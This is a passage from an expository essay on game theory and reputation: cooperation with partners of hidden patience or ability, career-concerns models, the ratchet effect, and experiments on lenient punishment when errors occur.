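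These results do not contradict the running example, because the hidden fact is of a different kind. Players can make their environment worse by defecting, so knowing its state helps them respond to what they have done, whereas an ability type stays the same whatever anyone does. However, one of the simulated games shows a mechanism like the example's. In that game, players who have fallen into the worse state and then both cooperate return to the better one only 20% of the time. Some informed players continue cooperating after mutual cooperation only in the better state. This allows less cooperative strategies, including constant defection, to appear, whereas uninformed populations almost always use ordinary win-stay lose-shift.

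### Hidden patience

The best-developed theory of cooperation with unknown partners concerns patience. In the model of hidden patience described earlier, a player needs a δ of at least 1/3 to cooperate, even with a partner certain to use grim trigger. Maor and Solan prove that if the partner may defect from the start, the player must also believe that the partner will cooperate with probability at least (1 − δ)/(2δ).

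At this probability, the expected loss from opening with cooperation equals the expected gain. If the partner is a defector, the player loses 1 by cooperating, since it gets 0 instead of 1 in the first round. If the partner cooperates, continued cooperation is worth (3δ − 1)/(1 − δ) more than defecting. In equilibrium, players who are supposed to defect must also believe the partner will cooperate with at most this probability, or they would prefer to cooperate too.

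In these equilibria, hiding patience never adds cooperation, because an impatient player defects whatever its partner knows. Both players need a δ of at least 1/3 even when everything is known, and doubt about the partner only raises that requirement. Hiding ability can add cooperation because a low-ability agent may be willing to cooperate, and its partner stays willing too if it doesn't know the agent's ability.

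In Maor and Solan's signalling example, player 1 is known to have a δ of 0.5. Player 2 is either patient, with a δ of 0.5, or impatient, with a δ of 0.25, and the probability that it is patient is below one half. That probability is too low for player 1 to open with cooperation, so it defects in the first round and watches what player 2 does. A patient player 2 cooperates in that round, accepting a payoff of 0, and both players cooperate from round 2 on. Player 2 then earns a discounted total of 3, compared with 2 from constant defection. The signal is credible because an impatient player 2 would get at most 1.08 by sending it and then defecting, compared with 1.33 from defecting throughout.

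#### Nearly complete information

Maor and Solan show that players who know each other's patience almost exactly may or may not behave as if they knew it exactly, depending on what "almost" means.

Suppose each player thinks the other's discount factor, δ, lies within 0.01 of its own, with every value in that range equally likely. Two players with a δ of 0.45 are then each certain that the other is patient enough to cooperate, and each is certain that the other is certain. Yet they can't cooperate from the start under grim trigger.

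Players whose patience, δ, is just above 1/3 defect because they need to be almost sure that their partner will cooperate, but see about an even chance that the partner's δ is below 1/3. Slightly more patient players then see about an even chance that their partner is one of these defectors. They need better than even odds of cooperation, so they defect too. The same reasoning applies to increasingly patient players until δ reaches 1/2, where even odds are enough. The cutoff for cooperation therefore rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and reducing the range of error does not return it to 1/3.

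A similar calculation applies to ability. Suppose that an agent's help can have any value b, that δ is 0.5, and that each agent believes its partner's ability is close to its own, with errors equally likely in either direction. (This extension of the running example is an illustration, not a published result.) With full knowledge, two agents can cooperate if b is at least 2. With these small private errors, an agent cooperates only if it thinks its partner will cooperate with a probability of at least 1/(b − 1), which falls to one half only when b reaches 3. Two agents whose help is worth 2.5 would therefore defect, even though each estimates the other's ability accurately.

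Maor and Solan show, however, that players can cooperate almost as often as they could with complete information if they always have nearly common knowledge of the facts, meaning that the facts are common q-belief with q close to 1. Suppose that there are finitely many possible pairs of discount factors, that the players start from the same probabilities, and that each is always at least 99% sure that some pair is common 0.99-belief. Then the chance that both are patient enough but fail to cooperate is below 3%. The strategies form only an approximate equilibrium, in which a player could gain a little by deviating.

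So a rough score that both agents see may support cooperation better than two precise private estimates. But this advice applies to ability only to a limited extent because, in the running example, making a low score common knowledge also makes it common knowledge that a high-ability partner has no reason to continue.

#### Waiting for the other to begin

Players who would cooperate with a patient partner may still wait for the partner to cooperate first. In *Signaling and tacit collusion in an infinitely repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Harrington and Zhao (2012) illustrate this with two neighboring gas stations that would both profit from higher prices. Each manager would lose customers by raising the price alone, and neither can tell whether the other is also waiting or doesn't intend to cooperate. Harrington and Zhao cite evidence from Quebec that charging a few cents more per liter than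 competitors for a few hours can cut a station's sales for the day by 35% to 50%. Cooperation here means collusion against customers, but the players face the same problem as in the running example.

In the model, a patient player can sustain cooperation under grim trigger, and an impatient player always defects. Players see each other's actions but not their patience. If patient players are common enough, there is an equilibrium in which they all cooperate in the first round. With the running example's payoffs and δ = 0.5, the required share is 1/3, the same as for high-ability agents whose first act reveals their type. The shares match because low-ability agents in that version also defect from the start.

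There is also an equilibrium in which nobody ever cooperates. In a third kind, patient players choose at random whether to cooperate first or wait. Once one player cooperates, the other does so in the next round if it is patient. Harrington and Zhao focus on this third kind because cooperation often takes time to appear in markets and experiments, even though the players would be better off cooperating immediately.

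As long as both players defect, each becomes more doubtful that the other is patient, and the chance that either cooperates first falls. It never reaches zero, so patient players never give up entirely. But when a player loses a lot by cooperating alone, the chance can fall so fast that two patient players never start cooperating.

In Harrington and Zhao's example, mutual cooperation is worth 1 a round, mutual defection is worth 0, a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator loses 1. With δ = 0.8 and an initial belief of 50% that the partner is patient, two patient players have a 36% chance of never cooperating. By Bayes' rule, each round of waiting multiplies the odds that a player is patient by the probability that a patient player would have waited. The belief falls toward 37.5% but never below it, so the odds fall from 1 toward 0.6. A patient player therefore has a 0.6 chance of waiting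 forever, and the chance that both do is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%.

The same method gives a worse result for the running example. An agent that opens alone has to cooperate for two rounds before it can see a reply. With a low-ability partner, it loses 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. With a high-ability partner that is still waiting, it loses 1 in the first round and then gets 3 a round, for a discounted total of 2. Opening is therefore worthwhile only if the agent believes the chance that its partner has high ability is above 3/7, or about 43%. If that belief starts at 50%, Harrington and Zhao's formula gives a probability of only 7% that a high-ability agent opens in round 1. The chance that two high-ability agents never cooperate is then (3/4)², or about 56%, although they could have cooperated from the first round if both had expected it.

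In Harrington and Zhao's model of two firms with unequal market shares, the firm that gains more from cooperation is less likely to open first. If δ is 0.8 and the larger firm would get three quarters of the joint profit, then by their formulas it opens with a probability of about 18% each round, and the smaller firm with a probability of about 53%. The larger firm is willing to open only if its rival won't wait forever, but the more often the rival opens, the more the larger firm gains by waiting. Because the larger firm has more at stake, its rival must open more often to keep it indifferent between opening and waiting.

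Whether two patient players can fail to cooperate forever depends on how much a player loses by cooperating first. If a lone cooperator gets at least as much as it would from mutual defection, then while neither has cooperated, a patient player starts cooperating with the same probability in every round, and two patient players almost surely cooperate in the end. Airlines reduced this loss by announcing price increases in advance and, if rivals did not follow, withdrawing them before selling any tickets at the new price.

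## Why do agents try less once their ability is established?

An agent whose ability is in doubt has a reason to try hard even if nobody threatens to punish it. Good results now lead others to expect better results from it later, so they pay it or help it more. This reason weakens as its ability becomes known, because each new result then changes others' beliefs less. Economists have studied this mainly for employees and firms.

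### Holmström's model of career concerns

Bengt Holmström's model, which dates from 1982, has one manager and many competing employers. In each period,

output = ability + effort + noise.

Nobody, including the manager, knows the manager's ability at the start. Employers see output but cannot tell how much of it came from effort. They cannot tie pay to results, so they pay in advance, and competition makes them pay as much as they expect the manager to produce.

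Effort earns the manager nothing extra in the period in which it is made, but higher output makes employers think the manager is more able, which raises later pay. Employers foresee this, so they work out how hard the manager has reason to try, subtract that amount from output, and treat the rest as ability plus noise. In equilibrium they estimate effort correctly, so it does not mislead them. The manager still has to make the effort because employers would take lower output as a sign of lower ability.

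Suppose that ability and noise follow normal distributions (bell curves). The precision of a belief is one divided by its variance, so higher precision means less doubt. Let h_ε be the precision of a single observation and h_t the precision of the employers' belief at the start of period t. Each observation adds h_ε, so h_t = h_1 + (t − 1)h_ε. An extra unit of output in period t raises the employers' estimate of ability k periods later by h_ε/h_(t+k), and pay rises by the same amount. The manager works up to the point where

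marginal cost of effort in period t = Σ δ^k · h_ε / h_(t+k), summed over k ≥ 1.

The left side is the cost of a little more effort, and the right side is what it adds to future pay. With δ = 0.9 and h_1 = h_ε = 1, an extra unit of output in period 1 raises pay by 1/2 in period 2, 1/3 in period 3, 1/4 in period 4 and so on. The discounted total is 0.9/2 + 0.81/3 + 0.729/4 + …, or about 1.56. The same calculation for later periods gives:

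| Period | Value of an extra unit of effort to the manager |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.53 |

If effort of a costs a²/2, the figures in the table are also the manager's effort levels. The efficient level is 1, because a unit of effort produces a unit of output, so this manager works too hard for three periods and not hard enough afterwards. A manager who made no effort in period 1 would save 1.21 in effort costs and lose future pay worth 2.43.

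The decline in effort depends only on how much employers know about the manager, so managers with good and bad records slow down equally. The lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that effort in this model does not depend on luck.

The condition above corrects the one Holmström published in 1999. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, shows that the published version starts the sum in the current period, although employers have already paid for that period. In the example, this error would raise the first figure from 1.56 to 2.56. Heinsalu also corrects the condition for changing ability and finds that the results stay qualitatively the same, though one of them needs the extra assumption that even the smallest effort has some marginal cost. Without that assumption, a manager who is happy to do some work for nothing would keep doing that amount instead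 of stopping completely.

### Ability that keeps changing

Effort can last if ability changes at random from period to period. Old results then become less relevant, and employers never become certain. Their belief settles at a constant precision, at which each new observation removes as much doubt as the latest change in ability adds. If μ is the weight that employers then give to their old belief, and 1 − μ the weight they give to the latest result, the value of an extra unit of effort is

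δ(1 − μ)/(1 − δμ).

Suppose the random changes in ability have half the variance of the noise in output. Then μ is 0.5, and with δ = 0.9 the manager's effort is worth 0.82 in every period. This is less than the 1.56 in the first period of the fixed-ability example, because a good result affects pay for a shorter time. But with fixed ability, the value of effort falls to 0.53 by period 10, which is below 0.82. Even when the changes have only about 1% of the variance of the noise, effort is worth 0.47 in the long run.

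Ability may also depend on earlier effort, as it does for a restaurant that trains its cooks. The MIT notes describe a model of this kind by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, in which a firm's investment affects its later quality and customers learn about quality from occasional events. If those events are breakthroughs that prove high quality, a firm invests when its reputation is low and stops when it is high. If they are breakdowns that prove low quality, a firm invests when its reputation is high, to protect it, and stops when it is low. So whether agents try less once others think well of them depends on whether news is more likely to establish their reputation or destroy it.

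### Competent and inept firms

In Holmström's model, an able manager produces more than a less able one even when neither makes an effort. But in Mailath and Samuelson's market, a competent firm that makes no effort does no better than an inept one. Competent firms therefore try hard to separate themselves from inept ones, and customers pay according to the quality they expect.

The incentive to try disappears once customers are nearly certain that a firm is competent. In the earlier example, a competent firm that tries succeeds with probability 0.9, while an inept or idle one succeeds with probability 0.4. If a success is worth 1 to customers and they expect competent firms to try, they will pay 0.4 plus half the probability that the firm is competent. When that probability is 0.5, a success raises it to 0.69 and a failure lowers it to 0.14, so the next price is 0.27 higher after a success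 than after a failure. After ten successes, the probability is 0.9997, and a failure lowers it only to 0.998. The price then falls by less than 0.001, and a competent firm would do better to save the cost of trying.

Customers can foresee that competent firms will stop trying once they reach a certain reputation, so they will not pay extra for it. Reaching that reputation therefore earns a firm nothing, which removes the reason to try at slightly lower reputations too. The same reasoning applies at each lower reputation, so no firm tries at all. Holmström's manager does make an effort at first, because a reputation for ability remains valuable even when employers know that able managers will eventually slow down.

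Mailath and Samuelson solve this problem by allowing the firm's owner to be replaced. Suppose there is a 10% chance in each period that a new owner takes over without customers noticing, and half of new owners are competent. Customers then never think the firm is more than about 91% likely to be competent, however many successes it has. A failure when customers are at that maximum lowers the probability to 62% and the price by 0.14. The same reasoning applies whenever the person or system operating under a name can change without others noticing, as when a company updates the AI model behind a service.

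According to the MIT notes, an equilibrium in which competent firms always try exists for any chance of replacement strictly between zero and one, provided the cost of effort is low enough. If replacement is certain in every period, customers can learn nothing about the present owner from the past, and nobody tries. An equilibrium without effort also exists when replacement is not certain, because customers who expect no effort from anyone pay the same whatever a firm's reputation.

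Competent firms thus need inept ones in the market. In *Your Reputation Is Who You're Not, Not Who You'd Like To Be* (1998), Mailath and Samuelson show that a competent firm trying to separate itself from inept ones may not choose the most efficient level of effort.

When owners can sell a firm's name, a competent newcomer is most likely to buy an average reputation and build it up. Inept newcomers do better to buy a low reputation, or to buy a high one and run it down. In the example, success improves an average reputation a lot but adds little to one already at 0.99, which suggests why a competent buyer finds a top reputation less attractive. An inept owner who starts at 0.99 can fail for some time before customers stop blaming bad luck.

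Agents trying to distinguish themselves from worse types can also end up doing the wrong work. The MIT notes give an example from Ely and Välimäki in which motorists cannot tell whether their cars need a tune-up or a new engine. Bad mechanics always replace the engine. A good mechanic who has recently had to replace many engines therefore looks like a bad one, and has a reason to give the next car a tune-up even if it needs an engine. Motorists foresee this and stay away. If the mechanic is patient enough, this can destroy almost all business, even when bad mechanics are rare.

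### When better information weakens effort

More accurate information about results strengthens an agent's reason to try, because each result becomes a better sign of what the agent did. But it also makes people surer of the agent's ability, which weakens that reason. *The Quality of Information and Incentives for Effort* (Moav and Neeman, 2010) shows that the second effect can outweigh the first. In its model, only competent producers can make high-quality goods, and doing so is costly. Inspectors pass or fail each good, sometimes wrongly, and consumers see a producer's last few results. In one equilibrium, more precise inspection strengthens incentives up to a threshold and weakens them beyond it.

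Suppose that a good product is worth 1, half of producers are competent, consumers see the last ten results, and a producer has just passed nine inspections in a row. If inspections are right 52% of the time, making a good product next raises the following price by about 0.0014 on average. If they are right 57% of the time, the gain is 0.0054. At 90%, it is less than one ten-millionth, because consumers are almost certain that this producer is competent and would treat a failure as the inspector's mistake.

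A producer can rely on its past record only if consumers remember it. Moav and Neeman note that if consumers saw only the latest result, better inspection would always strengthen incentives.

Halving the variance of the noise in the earlier example of Holmström's model also raises the first-period value of effort, from 1.56 to 1.83. Moav and Neeman attribute the difference between their model and Holmström's to two assumptions. Their producers know their own type, unlike Holmström's manager, and effort is useful only to producers with ability, whereas in Holmström's model it can make up for a lack of ability. Rodina (2017), in *Information Design and Career Concerns*, gives a more general condition based on how effort changes what results reveal about ability. Effort doesn't change this in Holmström's model, but in the competent firm's case it is the only thing that makes the firm's results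 differ from an inept firm's.

*Data and incentives* (Liang and Madsen, 2024) shows that new data about workers can lower or raise their average effort, depending on whether the data concern lasting quality or a temporary shock to results. To see both effects in Holmström's condition, suppose first that employers see a test score that is as good a guide to ability as one period's output. The manager is then in the same position as one who has already worked for a period, and the first-period value of effort falls from 1.56 to 1.23. If employers instead learn about market conditions that explain half the variance of the noise, the value rises to 1.83.

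Employers can also discourage effort directly by adding a measure that rises with talent but falls with effort, according to a result by Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole that Moav and Neeman describe. Spare time might be such a measure. If two people do equally good work and one finishes early, that person looks more talented, so both have a reason to work fewer hours when their employer can see how long they work.

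An employer can preserve doubt about ability by choosing whom to hire. In *Recruitment, training and career concerns*, Bar-Isaac and Ganuza (2008) find that effort rises with the variance of believed ability. They compare rejecting more of the worst applicants with finding more of the best, where both policies raise average ability by the same amount. Workers have more reason to prove themselves when the employer finds more of the best, because this leaves a variance of 0.062, compared with 0.037 when it rejects more of the worst.

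### Competition between firms

The argument that established firms stop trying assumes that customers react only slightly when their beliefs change slightly. *Reputation and Competition* (Hörner, 2002) points out that this assumption can fail under competition, because a customer who can switch firms compares her firm with its rivals rather than judging it on its own.

The "good" and "bad" firms in Hörner's model correspond to competent and inept ones. Customers see their own firm's results and can leave freely. In the equilibria he focuses on, all firms with equally long records charge the same price, and customers leave after a single failure. Leaving is rational because rivals with equally long records have never failed, so even if the failure makes a firm look only slightly worse, customers can get something better at the same price. Since a firm that fails once loses all its customers,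 good firms keep trying however good their reputation is.

With success rates of 0.9 for good firms and 0.4 for bad ones, 10% of the good firms still in the market fail each period despite trying, and have to leave. After ten periods, about 35% of the original good firms remain, compared with about one in 10,000 of the bad ones. Customers know that nearly all remaining firms are good, but they still abandon any firm that fails.

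Firms that survive are rewarded with higher prices. If high effort costs c and δ is 0.9, Hörner's formulas give an opening price of −0.8c, so a new firm in effect pays customers to try it. The price then rises toward 1.2c. The low opening price deters firms that would otherwise enter, make no effort and leave with a profit.

This discipline weakens if customers lose something by switching, because they eventually become so sure of an established firm that one failure won't make them leave. Firms that fail may also keep customers by cutting their prices. Hörner finds that effort can then last only if it burdens firms very little, because they lose less by failing and attract fewer new customers by succeeding.

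### Imitating a committed agent

In the older approach to reputation, agents try to pass for a committed type rather than to distinguish themselves from an inept one. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) uses this idea to explain why people cooperate in games with a known last round, although backward induction predicts constant defection.

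Suppose A and B play 100 rounds. A thinks there is a small probability q that B can only play tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. Otherwise B is an ordinary self-interested player. If an ordinary B departs from tit-for-tat, A learns that B is ordinary. Backward induction then applies and both defect until the end, so B gains at most one round's payoff from defecting against a cooperator. If B imitates tit-for-tat instead, A still has reason to cooperate, because many rounds of cooperation with a tit-for-tat player would be worth a lot. An ordinary B therefore does better to imitate tit-for-tat while enough rounds remain.

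Kreps and colleagues calculate how many rounds must remain for B to be sure to imitate tit-for-tat. With the payoffs of two high-ability agents in the running example and q = 0.1, B is sure to do so as long as more than 42 rounds remain, which covers at least the first 58 of 100 rounds, or the first 958 of 1,000. They also prove an upper limit on the number of rounds in which either player defects, and this limit does not depend on the length of the game. Their limits are loose, so cooperation may last longer than they guarantee.

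Even if A knows that B is ordinary, B will still imitate tit-for-tat as long as B is not sure that A knows, and A will do better to act as if deceived. However, if the players wonder only whether the other enjoys mutual cooperation, cooperation requires doubt on both sides, and even then it is not guaranteed. Andreoni and Miller tested the model directly in an experiment in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and report that it seems to predict behavior well.

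In the early rounds, A learns nothing about B, because an ordinary B and a tit-for-tat B act alike. A's belief therefore stays at 10%, and B still has an incentive to imitate tit-for-tat. Competent firms that work to distinguish themselves, by contrast, gradually remove the doubt that gave them a reason to work. Imitation has this advantage only if A sees B's actions exactly. If A saw only noisy results, A might become confident in B and start to blame poor results on bad luck, and B could then slack off too.

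### Partners who can punish

In the market models, customers and employers respond to a bad result only because it changes what they expect. Even in Hörner's model, customers who leave a firm do so because another firm now looks better. In *Reputation and competition* (1999), an earlier version of his paper, Hörner notes that his model has no punishment phases like those in standard repeated games.

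A partner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can respond more strongly, because it can stop cooperating after a defection even if it remains certain that the agent has high ability. This threat lets two high-ability agents in the running example cooperate at a δ of 0.5, although neither has any ability left to prove. Kreps and colleagues likewise note that players whose game has no last round can cooperate even when they know each other's types.

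Mailath and Samuelson, like Hörner, concentrate on strategies that depend on the past only through what it shows about a firm. Grim trigger is excluded because it responds to what the partner did even when that reveals nothing new. The MIT notes treat the restriction as reasonable for describing markets but a problem for anyone who wants to show which equilibrium should occur. The restriction is poorly suited to two agents who deal with each other for a long time and can make their help depend on each other's conduct.

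For such agents, established ability can support cooperation. As the running example showed, agents can cooperate at a lower δ when they know their partner has high ability. Partners are therefore more willing to help an agent with a reputation for high ability, and that agent stands to lose their help if it defects.

The market result still applies to partners who see outcomes but not effort. If an agent has proved its ability and its partner attributes every failure to bad luck, the agent can shirk without losing anything. To prevent this, the partner must sometimes withhold help after a failure, even when it believes the agent tried.

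## How should failure be punished when inability looks like unwillingness?

A partner who sees only results may mistakenly punish an agent that tried and failed, or excuse one that did not try. Most rules that make one of these errors rarer make the other more common. Hidden ability makes it harder to decide when to punish, because a low-ability agent doing its best and a high-ability agent doing very little can produce the same record of failures.

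### Punishing after two failures in a row

Suppose that a high-ability agent succeeds 95% of the time when it tries, and a low-ability agent succeeds 60% of the time when it tries. Either agent succeeds 30% of the time when it shirks. These figures are invented for illustration. The partner punishes after two failures in a row.

| Agent | Fails in a given round | Fails in both of two rounds | Fails twice in a row at least once in ten rounds |
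|---|---|---|---|
| High ability, tries | 5% | 0.25% | 2% |
| Low ability, tries | 40% | 16% | 71% |
| Shirks | 70% | 49% | 99% |

Waiting for a second failure helps the partner tell shirkers from honest low-ability agents. A shirker is 1.75 times as likely as an honest low-ability agent to fail once, but about three times as likely to fail twice in a row. Over a longer relationship, though, most honest low-ability agents fail twice in a row at some point. If the punishment is permanent, as under grim trigger, 71% of them lose their partner within ten rounds.

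Suppose that 40% of agents are honest with high ability, 40% are honest with low ability, and 20% shirk. Among those who fail in both of their first two rounds, about 60% are shirkers, 39% are honest low-ability agents, and less than 1% are honest high-ability agents. If the partner assumes that everyone who fails twice is a shirker, it is wrong in about two cases out of five, and nearly all the agents it misjudges have low ability.

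The partner cannot remove this burden just by waiting longer. Suppose that trying reduces an agent's payoff by 1 per round and that agents care only about their average payoff. An agent whose last result was good has a reason to try only if it would lose enough from a failure, counting the higher risk of punishment in the next round. Trying raises a low-ability agent's chance of success by 30 percentage points, so the agent must lose at least 1/0.3, or about 3.3, from each failure. It fails in 40% of rounds even when it tries, so it loses at least 1.33 a round on average to punishment, which is more than it loses by trying. A high-ability agent must lose at least 1/0.65, or about 1.5, from each failure, and its average loss is only 0.08 a round.

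These minimum losses are the same whether the partner punishes after one failure or after two. A partner that waits for the second failure punishes less often but has to punish more heavily. The penalty must be larger when trying makes less difference, and no penalty is large enough for an inept agent.

Under the two-failure rule, the penalty must be at least 12 to keep a low-ability agent trying in every round, and at least 32 for a high-ability agent. High-ability agents need the larger penalty because a first failure puts them at little risk, since they can try hard in the next round and will almost certainly succeed.

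If the penalty is 20 for everyone and the count restarts after each punishment, a low-ability agent does best to try in every round, but is still punished about 11 times in 100 rounds. A high-ability agent does best to try only after a failure. It shirks in 59 rounds out of 100 and is punished about twice. The same rule can therefore punish an agent that always tries more than five times as often as one that shirks in most rounds.

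A penalty above 32 would make both types try, but every agent the partner punished would then be an honest one.

### Why an able agent may want to look weak

The partner could instead base its leniency on how able it believes an agent is. If it punished apparently able agents after one failure and apparently weak ones after three in a row, honest agents of both types would face similar risks of punishment. The high-ability agent would fail in 5% of rounds, and the low-ability agent would fail every round in 6.4% of three-round runs.

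But this kind of leniency gives a high-ability agent a reason to look weak. If its partner believes it has low ability, it can shirk and expect the partner to excuse the first two failures. It may also have a reason to fail now so that its partner expects less of it later.

In a related problem, which economists call the ratchet effect, people hold back because good performance today leads to higher demands tomorrow. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) studies this problem in a centrally planned economy. A firm knows how productive it is, but the planner doesn't. The planner sets a pay scheme, observes the firm's output, and sets a new scheme for a second period. A common scheme has a quota and a bonus for each unit produced above it.

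If the planner knows that a firm is productive, it can set the quota high enough to leave the firm no profit. If the planner is unsure, it has to set a quota that a less productive firm can also accept, and a productive firm then makes a profit. Freixas and colleagues prove that under the planner's best one-period scheme, a productive firm makes more profit the more likely the planner thinks it is to be unproductive.

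Another example with invented figures shows what hiding is worth. Suppose that producing y units costs a productive firm y²/4 and an unproductive firm y²/2, and that the bonus is always 1 per unit above the quota. If the quota is 0.5, an unproductive firm does best to produce 1 unit, and its bonus just covers its cost of 0.5. Under the same quota, a productive firm produces 2 units at a cost of 1, receives 1.5 and keeps 0.5. The planner will raise the quota to 1 if it learns that the firm is productive, which eliminates this profit.

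Now take a productive firm facing a quota of 0.5 in the first of two periods:

| | Profit in period 1 | Quota in period 2 | Profit in period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces 2 and reveals its ability | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Produces 1 and looks unproductive | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Hiding its ability costs a productive firm 0.25 now and gains it 0.5 later, so hiding is profitable if the discount factor δ is above 0.5. The planner can make hiding more expensive by raising the first-period bonus. If δ is 0.9, the later profit is worth 0.45 today. With a first-period bonus of 1.4 and a quota that still leaves an unproductive firm no profit, hiding costs the productive firm 0.49, so it reveals its ability. Freixas and colleagues likewise find that the planner may accept a first-period scheme that would be wasteful in a single period, because it makes firms reveal what they know.

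The planner's problem is worse when ability levels lie close together. If a firm that would normally produce 2 units imitates one that would normally produce 1.9, it loses only 0.0025 in the first period and gains 0.05 in the second. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1985) studies a model in which the principal, who sets the terms, sees an agent's performance but not its ability or effort. In that model, no first-period scheme leads every type to reveal itself, and much of the outcome is pooling, in which agents of different abilities perform identically.

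An agent may have an incentive to shirk even if it knows no more about its ability than its partner does. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* models a job whose difficulty neither side knows at first. If the agent secretly shirks, the principal takes the poor result as a sign that the job is hard, which benefits the agent later. Stronger rewards for success might deter shirking, but they tempt the agent to overwork now and quit if the principal concludes that the job is easy. Bhaskar finds that when effort can take any value in a range, no scheme can get the agent to choose an intermediate effort level in the first period.

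### When hiding ability pays

Holmström's managers want to look able because employers compete for them. In the ratchet models, agents hide their ability because a single party sets the terms and demands more when it learns what they can do. Whether an agent wants to look able therefore depends on who gains when others learn of its ability.

In a repeated game, an agent may have an incentive to look more able and another to look less able, because its partner may leave a weak agent and demand more of an able one. In the running example, suppose that a high-ability agent can halve its cost, from 1 to 0.5, by giving help worth only 1.5. Its partner also has high ability, believes the agent has low ability, and keeps helping only if that is worthwhile.

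- At δ = 0.5, the partner stops after the first round, because help worth 1.5 is not enough to keep it cooperating. The agent gets 3.5 by hiding its ability and 6 by using it in full.
- At δ = 0.8, the partner keeps cooperating even with a low-ability agent. The agent gets a total of 17.5 by hiding its ability and 15 by using it. The partner's gain falls from 3 a round to 0.5.

An agent benefits from hiding its ability here only if its partner is patient enough to keep a weak agent, so the patience that normally supports cooperation also makes it easier to feign inability. Giving less help must also require less from the agent. If giving help worth 1.5 required as much from the agent as giving help worth 4, it would gain nothing by hiding its ability unless its partner also excused more failures or asked for less in other ways.

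### Committing to fixed demands

The motive to hide ability disappears if the partner can promise not to raise its demands. In the quota example, suppose the planner fixes the quota at 0.5 for both periods, whatever the firm produces. A productive firm that holds back then loses 0.25 and gains nothing. Laffont and Tirole (1988) note that if the principal can commit itself and ability stays the same throughout the relationship, the best scheme is the best one-period scheme.

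The planner may not keep the promise. Once a productive firm has produced 2 units, the planner knows that it could raise the quota and take the firm's remaining 0.5. A firm that expects this will hold back from the start. Freixas and colleagues assume that the planner cannot commit itself, because they consider this closer to how planners behave in practice.

Partial commitment may be enough. Laffont and Tirole describe a model by Baron and Besanko in which a regulator may revise its terms but must treat the firm fairly, and firms of different ability can reveal themselves in the first period. An outside option can also help. Roland and Sekkat argue in *Market Socialism and the Managerial Labour Market* that a large enough private sector makes a socialist government's promises to its managers credible, because the managers can go elsewhere.

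When abilities differ, fixed demands have the same problem as punishing everyone by one rule. At δ = 0.8 in the running example, the partner could commit to stop helping anyone whose help is worth less than 4. High-ability agents would then have no reason to hold back, but the partner would also lose the 0.5 a round it could gain from each agent that really has low ability.

Offering a fixed choice of terms avoids some of this loss. In one scheme that Freixas and colleagues analyze, the planner offers two combinations of output and pay, one for each type of firm. The productive firm must earn at least as much from its own combination as from the other. To make pretending to be unproductive less attractive, the planner asks the unproductive firm to produce less than would otherwise be efficient. A partner could similarly offer a choice between generous help with strict standards and less help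 with lenient ones. This prevents high-ability agents from pretending to be less able only if they expect the partner to keep the terms after seeing their choice.

### How people respond to accidental defections

Laboratory experiments on punishment under uncertainty have mostly used accidents rather than differences in ability. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) reports an experiment in which 384 people at Harvard played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and the computer sometimes reversed a player's choice. The chance of a reversal was 1/8 in the main treatments, and each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another. Players knew these odds and saw what their partner did, but not what the partner had meant to do. The benefit of cooperation was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times its cost.

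The paper calls players lenient if they keep cooperating after a partner's first defection, and forgiving if they return to cooperation after punishing. Players were lenient in 63% to 67% of cases when the benefit of cooperation was at least twice its cost, but in fewer than a third when the benefit was only 1.5 times the cost and mutual defection was the only equilibrium.

Accidents made people more lenient. The table shows three treatments in which the benefit was four times the cost:

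| Chance that the computer reverses a choice | Rounds with cooperation | Lenient after a first defection | Forgiving after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Leniency was also profitable when cooperation brought a large benefit. When the benefit was four times the cost and the error rate was 1/8, Fudenberg and colleagues estimate that 20% of players used "tit-for-two-tats", which punishes for one round after two defections in a row. They calculate that it earned an average of 29.7 per game against the mix of strategies in use, compared with 24.0 for grim trigger and 21.0 for constant defection. When the benefit was only 1.5 times the cost, constant defection earned the most.

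Tit-for-two-tats has the same weakness as the two-failure rule in the numerical example. If everyone else uses it, a player gains by defecting every other round. Fudenberg and colleagues found little sign that anyone exploited this, although a player who defected first and then used tit-for-two-tats would have earned slightly more than any strategy people used. The margin was only 0.2% with the highest benefit, so players had little to gain by discovering this strategy. With larger gains or more experience, people might learn to exploit leniency.

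FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication of the study and records it as successful.

The computer's errors resemble inability because players could not prevent them. But every player in a session had the same error rate, and everyone knew it. The experiment shows that people excuse failures when accidents are common. It does not show that they excuse a weak partner more readily than an able one.

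### Seeing what a partner intended

A partner can avoid both errors if it can see whether an agent tried. In *It's the thought that counts*, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2013) tested how much this helps by running similar games in which players saw both their partner's choice and the move the computer carried out. They compared these with error-free games and games in which intentions were hidden, with 338 participants in total.

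| Benefit of cooperation relative to its cost | Errors, intentions hidden | Errors, intentions visible | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 4 | 59% | 75% | 78% |

When players could see their partners' intentions, they cooperated in about the same share of rounds as in games without errors. When a partner's intention and action differed, players responded to the intention in 82% of cases. They also used simpler strategies, which suggests that players who can't see intentions look further back in a partner's record partly to work out what the partner meant.

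Some players still held outcomes against their partners. With the lower benefit, an estimated 15% used a strategy that counted accidental defections as real ones. With the higher benefit, an estimated 19% used one that punished partners only if they had both intended to defect and defected. People seem to pay more attention to outcomes when they meet only once. Rand and colleagues cite a single-encounter experiment by Cushman and others in which about 37% of subjects responded only to the outcome and none only to the intention.

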